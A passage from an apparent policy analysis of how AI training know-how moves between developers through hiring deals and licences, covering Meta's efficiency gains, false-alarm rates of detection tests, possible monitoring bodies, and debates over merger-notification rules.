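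Meta's own claim about efficiency is the most useful clue. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a nine-month rebuild of Meta's pretraining that changed the model's architecture, the training procedure and the choice of data. Meta trained a series of small models and extrapolated from them, concluding that it could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. Extra chips cannot explain that gain, because the claim is about how much computation is needed to match the same model. The rebuild also began around July 2025, as many of the recruits were arriving.

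A tenfold gain is less impressive when the rest of the field was improving too. If g is 6, a typical developer would have become six times more efficient in the same year. Meta's gain beyond that is 10/6, or about 1.7, which is worth

12 × ln(1.7) / ln(6) ≈ 3.5 months.

If g is 3, the excess is worth about 13 months, and if g is 10, there is no excess. The comparison is rough because Meta's figure covers only pretraining, and "less than a tenth" could mean much less. Llama 4 was also a weak starting point, so part of the gain may have come from correcting mistakes that other developers hadn't made.

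Meta's later scores don't suggest that the recruits made it permanently faster. Meta was 12.3 points below Epoch's frontier trend in April 2025 (about ten months behind) and 7.0 points below it a year later (about six months). By August 2026, with Muse Spark 1.2, it was 9.0 points below the extended trend (nearly eight months), though this last change is well within the error.

The evidence doesn't show how much of Meta's improvement came from hiring. The recruits probably contributed, since Meta rebuilt its training methods while they were there. But the whole overhaul may have added anywhere from 3 to 14 points, and hiring could account for almost none of that or most of it. Meta could narrow the range by testing which changes to its training recipe saved the most computation and checking who proposed them.

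### How long a method stays secret

A transfer can't gain a developer more time than the method would have stayed secret. If a recruit brings a method that would have taken 4.6 months to match, but her new employer would have read about it in three months anyway, the lead time is at most three months.

Some important advances have spread within a year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and R1 scored higher on Epoch's index. No other developer matched GPT-4 on the same index until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, but OpenAI's advantage may have been in computation as much as in methods.

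These intervals probably understate how long methods stay secret. They start at a product's release, but OpenAI must have had a working method for some time before it released o1-preview. Someone who left during that time could have given a competitor a head start of more than four months. The known cases are also a biased sample, because nobody can list the methods that are still secret.

Once OpenAI released o1-preview, competitors knew that reasoning models were possible. But a method that only makes pretraining cheaper may have no effect that customers can see. Competitors wouldn't know to look for it, so it could stay secret much longer than reasoning did.

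A lab that learns a secret still needs to run experiments. Epoch points out that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy published ideas. It doubts that ideas picked up from competitors could make up for having a tenth of those competitors' computation.

The gain also depends on the recipient's schedule. A developer that starts a large training run every six months may get nothing from learning a method one month early if no run starts during that month. But if the recruit arrives just before a run that would otherwise have started without the method, the developer could have the improved model six months sooner.

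## Combining the signals and limiting false alarms

Estimating how many months a developer gained from a transfer is of little use if the transfer never happened. A single source rarely settles whether it did, so an analyst should combine several and track how much each one proves and how often it is wrong.

### From a hire to a measured gain

The evidence can be arranged in order of strength, from a deal or a cluster of hires up to a measured gain.

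| Step | What establishes it | What would take the case further |
|---|---|---|
| A deal or cluster of hires | An announcement, a filing or an unusual flow of staff | Licence terms, or proof that the recruits worked on something the new employer lacked |
| Access to relevant technology | A licence, a right to technical information, embedded staff, or recruits with the right experience | Traces in the recipient's code, experiment records or weights, or an admission |
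| Use | Those traces, or both companies' account of joint work | A comparison of results with and without what the recipient gained |
| A measured gain | Training runs with and without the method, or a credible counterfactual | More comparisons, since any single one can mislead |

In most public cases, the evidence establishes access and little more. The CMA's decision on Microsoft and Inflection established access and gave some evidence of use, but no evidence of a capability gain. For Grok 4.5, there is evidence of use because SpaceXAI and Cursor both credited joint training, but neither has measured a gain.

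A case can also start with evidence of use. Musk's admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models established use, although the companies had no deal and the distillation didn't require anyone to change jobs. Meta's overhaul is harder to classify, because its models improved more than some comparisons would predict but there is no public evidence of which methods its recruits brought. An apparent gain is weak evidence of transfer without evidence of access and use.

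An analyst should record whether a case stopped because someone looked for stronger evidence and found none, or because nobody looked. The judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI before anyone had to compare the two companies' code, so the case provides little evidence about whether OpenAI used xAI's code or methods. If an independent expert had searched OpenAI's code and found nothing from xAI, that would have been real evidence against copying, but not against the use of methods that former xAI employees remembered.

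### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that AI developers enter 100 arrangements a year that could carry know-how, counting hiring deals, licences, partnerships and clusters of hires, and that five of them carry a material transfer. An analyst begins with a staff test, which looks for unusual flows of people. It catches 80% of the material transfers and wrongly flags 10% of the other arrangements. All these numbers are invented. They give

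5 × 0.8 = 4 true alarms, and 95 × 0.1 = 9.5 false ones.

Only 4 of the 13.5 alarms are correct, or about 30%. The test clears nine in ten harmless arrangements, but harmless arrangements outnumber material transfers 19 to 1, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

She then adds a score test, which checks for an unusual improvement in the recipient's models. It catches 60% of material transfers and wrongly flags 10% of the other cases, and its errors are independent of the staff test's. If she acts only when both tests raise an alarm, 72% of her alarms are correct, but she detects only 2.4 of the five transfers.

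| When the analyst acts | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Transfers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff test raises an alarm | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | 1 |
| Both tests do | 2.4 | 0.95 | 72% | 2.6 |
| Either test does | 4.6 | 18.05 | 20% | 0.4 |

The number of positive tests to require before acting depends on what happens next. If the next step is to read a public list of a model's contributors, a false alarm wastes an afternoon, so it makes sense to act on one positive test. An official should have at least two before demanding a company's internal documents.

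These results depend heavily on how many transfers are real. An alarm from both tests would be right 33% of the time if only one arrangement in 100 carried a material transfer, and 92% of the time if 20 did. Nobody knows the true rate. *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) counts five notable AI deals with this structure in two years, so most of 100 arrangements a year would have to be partnerships or hires that attract much less attention.

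The tests' error rates are also hard to measure, because an analyst needs confirmed transfers to check the tests against. If a test detected eight of ten confirmed cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

### When two signals share a cause

The improvement from 30% to 72% depends on the tests' errors being independent, and in practice they may not be. A developer whose last model disappointed might hire dozens of people from competitors, buy more chips, clean up its data and release a much better model a year later. Both tests would raise an alarm, even if the recruits had brought nothing useful from their old employers. Meta did most of this after Llama 4, so its hiring and its later scores are not independent evidence.

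Let q be the chance that the score test flags a harmless arrangement that the staff test has already flagged. If the score test still confirms 60% of the true alarms, the share of joint alarms that are right is

2.4 / (2.4 + 9.5q).

| q | Share of joint alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 72% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 30% | 46% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 60% | 30% |

If the score test confirms 60% of both true and false alarms, it adds no information. Requiring both tests would then lose, on average, 1.6 of the four transfers that the staff test caught.

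Checking each test separately wouldn't show that the tests tend to raise false alarms about the same arrangements. The score test could flag only 10% of all harmless arrangements, but the staff test could also have flagged most of that 10%. An analyst has to check how often the tests raise an alarm together in cases known to be harmless.

Sources can overlap in the same way. A news story and a commercial database may both rely on one engineer's LinkedIn profile, in which case they count as one piece of evidence. A staff list and a comparison of model weights overlap much less, so agreement between them is stronger evidence, but the comparison will miss cases where recruits brought only methods. In those cases, the old employer's consent to the hiring is a better second signal than a rise in scores, because a developer's general expansion could explain the higher scores but not why a competitor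 would give up its right to sue.

### Who could run the monitoring

| Possible monitor | Legal access | Skill | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition authority | Can compel contracts, internal documents and staff counts | Strong on deals and markets; would need help with training methods | Political pressure over which companies to pursue |
| Security agency | Some investment filings; intelligence and search powers within legal limits | Strong on theft and foreign recipients | Its government may also depend on the developers as suppliers |
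| AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models | Mostly what developers agree to show it | Strong on testing models; less experience with contracts | Needs developers' continued cooperation |
| Independent researchers | Public and purchased data | Varies; often strong on statistics or on models | Funding or future jobs from developers; some sell the data they analyse |

Competition authorities have the best record of collecting this kind of information. In February 2020, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to describe ten years of acquisitions they had not reported under the HSR Act. The resulting study, *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021), counted how many of the acquired companies' full-time employees, other than salespeople, went on to work for the buyer. Outsiders could not have assembled those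 figures reliably. But the study gave only totals, and it appeared 19 months after the orders, by which time much AI know-how would be out of date.

An authority that examines hiring also needs to be independent of the companies' political allies and opponents. The National Law Review reports that the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss FTC commissioners without cause, and that the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division left in February 2026 amid reports of clashes with the White House over merger enforcement. Officials under political pressure might examine one developer's hires closely and ignore another's.

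A security agency may be best placed to notice a foreign government's involvement, but it has less reason to care about a researcher who moves between two companies in San Francisco. It would probably also keep its work secret, so outsiders could not check how many of its alarms were false. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the US Department of War began requiring copies of some merger filings in February 2026, but those copies would not reveal a hiring deal for which nobody had filed.

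An AI safety institute could run provenance tests and judge whether a recruit's method was new to her employer. But a developer that expected the institute to report borrowed methods might show it less, which would weaken the institute's work on dangerous capabilities.

It would probably be most sensible for the competition authority to collect the information and for the institute's specialists to advise on a few difficult cases. Independent researchers could use published totals to check how often the alarms were right. In the United States, confidentiality rules would make it difficult for the authority to share information with the institute. The FTC and DOJ's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) asks how companies would respond if the agencies sought their permission to discuss filings with the Department of War. Discussing filings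 with a safety institute would presumably require the same permission or a change in the law.

### Proposals for notifying hiring deals

No government appears to have proposed requiring a filing for capability transfer itself. The nearest proposals concern competition, and most don't specify precisely when a filing would be required. The American request for comments did not suggest a number of employees, a price or licence terms that would require one.

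Some FTC staff think the existing law may be enough. A senior staff member argued that reverse acquihires clearly amount to acquiring assets (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). The same day, an official warned that companies could break the law by hiring a rival's workers en masse in high-value deals without filing (Kowarski, 2026, *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*).

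The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, disagrees. Its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) argue that neither hiring nor non-exclusive licensing requires a filing on its own, and that combining them for legitimate business reasons cannot create a duty to file. The association cites informal advice from FTC staff in 2008 that two licences, neither reportable alone, did not become reportable together. This advice supports the association's argument about licences, but it did not concern hiring a team of engineers whose know-how makes a licence useful.

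The agencies also proposed collecting information about employees and labour markets in ordinary merger filings, but Holyoak lists this among the proposals the FTC rejected before adopting its longer form in 2024. In Britain, an expert panel recommended in 2019 that designated digital companies tell the CMA about every acquisition they planned. Parliament adopted a narrower duty in 2024, which applies when a designated company's shareholding in another business passes certain levels.

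The European Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 would extend scrutiny to labour markets and to minority stakes without control, according to Crowell & Moring's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* (2026). McKee and Alhorr summarise remarks by the competition lawyer Lucy Chambers, who expects British and EU authorities to treat a hiring deal as a merger if it effectively transfers the start-up's "competitive capabilities". That criterion is close to a test for capability transfer, but it concerns which deals officials may examine and does not require companies to report them.

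| Proposal or position | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US request for comments, 2026 | None specified; covers hiring deals and some non-exclusive licences | Only a proposal, without a draft rule |
| FTC staff view, 2026 | High-value hiring of a rival's workers en masse | An interpretation of existing law that no court has settled |
| Employee information in US merger filings | A deal that already required a filing | Rejected in 2024 |
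| UK expert panel, 2019 | Any acquisition planned by a designated digital company | Only a proposal; the duty Parliament adopted depends on shareholdings |
| EU draft guidelines, 2026 | No new duty to file | Draft guidance on how to assess mergers |

None of these would clearly require two developers to report that they had embedded engineers in each other's teams or agreed to share training methods.

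A more useful trigger could depend on the agreements companies sign. For example, a developer might have to send a short notice if another developer granted it a licence or released it from legal claims, and it offered jobs to at least ten of that developer's technical staff within six months. Partners would send a notice if their agreement gave either of them access to the other's unpublished training methods. The notice would state the rights involved and the number of people in each kind of work, but not their names.

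This rule would have covered Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Nvidia's with Poolside and Google's much smaller one with Contextual AI. It would not cover the people Meta recruited from OpenAI without OpenAI's agreement, so an analyst would still need staff data to find them.

### Objections to monitoring

The CCIA argues that a reporting duty would weaken competition for specialists. Hiring deals often free employees from restrictive contracts and offer them much higher pay, and a company that expects an investigation may make fewer offers. Evidence on non-competes shows that legal obstacles can reduce job changes, so the concern is reasonable. Letting companies send a notice on the day they make the offers, with no waiting period, would remove much of the delay. Some deterrent effect would probably remain, but nobody appears to have measured it.

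Workers have more to fear from a misused alarm. If each arrangement in the earlier example involved ten people, the staff test would cast suspicion on 95 people in cases where nothing material had moved, and on 40 in cases where something had. Most of the 40 might have done nothing unlawful either. Notices about deals and teams reduce this risk because officials can use them to choose cases without a list of individuals. They could request names only when there is evidence that someone used confidential information. A team of ten at a well-known start-up would still be easy to identify, so the authority should publish only annual totals.

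Start-ups worry about the burden of new merger filing rules. Writing for a trade association of online businesses, Hedger (2026) notes in *Comment of NetChoice* that the FTC expected its longer merger form to increase the average preparation time from 37 hours to 105. He also reports that 58% of American start-up founders hope to sell their company, while only 17% aim to list it on a stock exchange. Engine's *The FTC and DOJ Want to Rewrite Merger Filing Rules* warns that new rules could change how founders, investors and employees think about joining a start-up.

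The work required depends on the form. Even at 105 hours each, notices for 100 arrangements would take 10,500 hours, about what six people work in a year. A short notice would take far less time, and the law could make the buyer responsible for sending it. Hedger himself recommends a short form for mergers that are unlikely to cause concern. Unexamined deals can also hurt start-ups. Siegel Singh argues that talented people will be less willing to join a start-up if the founders may leave with most of the reward.

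Companies could also change their deals to stay below a trigger. In Germany, after the competition authority blocked the ticketing company CTS Eventim from buying the booking agency Four Artists, CTS Eventim set up a new business and hired most of the agency's staff. The authority found that this did not trigger merger control, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Hire And Higher*. Under the illustrative rule above, a company could make nine offers and wait six months before making more.

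Counting offers over a full year would slow staged hiring, and an anti-avoidance rule could cover it. Companies also can't avoid a trigger based on a licence or release without losing the legal protection that these documents provide. The CCIA's warning about vague rules is still sound. Companies could not be sure when to file if they had to judge whether employees formed the "core" of a business, or whether a deal "functionally resembles" a takeover.

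The association also doubts that a new duty is needed. It points out that the Justice Department approved 99.5% of the mergers submitted to it in fiscal year 2025, and that two broad FTC studies found no systemic harm. The approval rate concerns competition, so it doesn't show how often know-how moved. The studies are weak evidence about hiring deals, because one covered three cloud partnerships and the other covered 616 transactions but excluded hiring events.

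Hedger would prefer targeted research to a wider filing duty, and such research would be a good place to start. The FTC could order the largest developers to report how many technical staff they had hired from one another over the past three years, which licences and releases came with those hires, and which of the resulting methods they had used. Start-ups would have no new forms to fill in. The answers would also give analysts some of the confirmed cases they need to estimate how many arrangements involve a material transfer and how often their tests are wrong.
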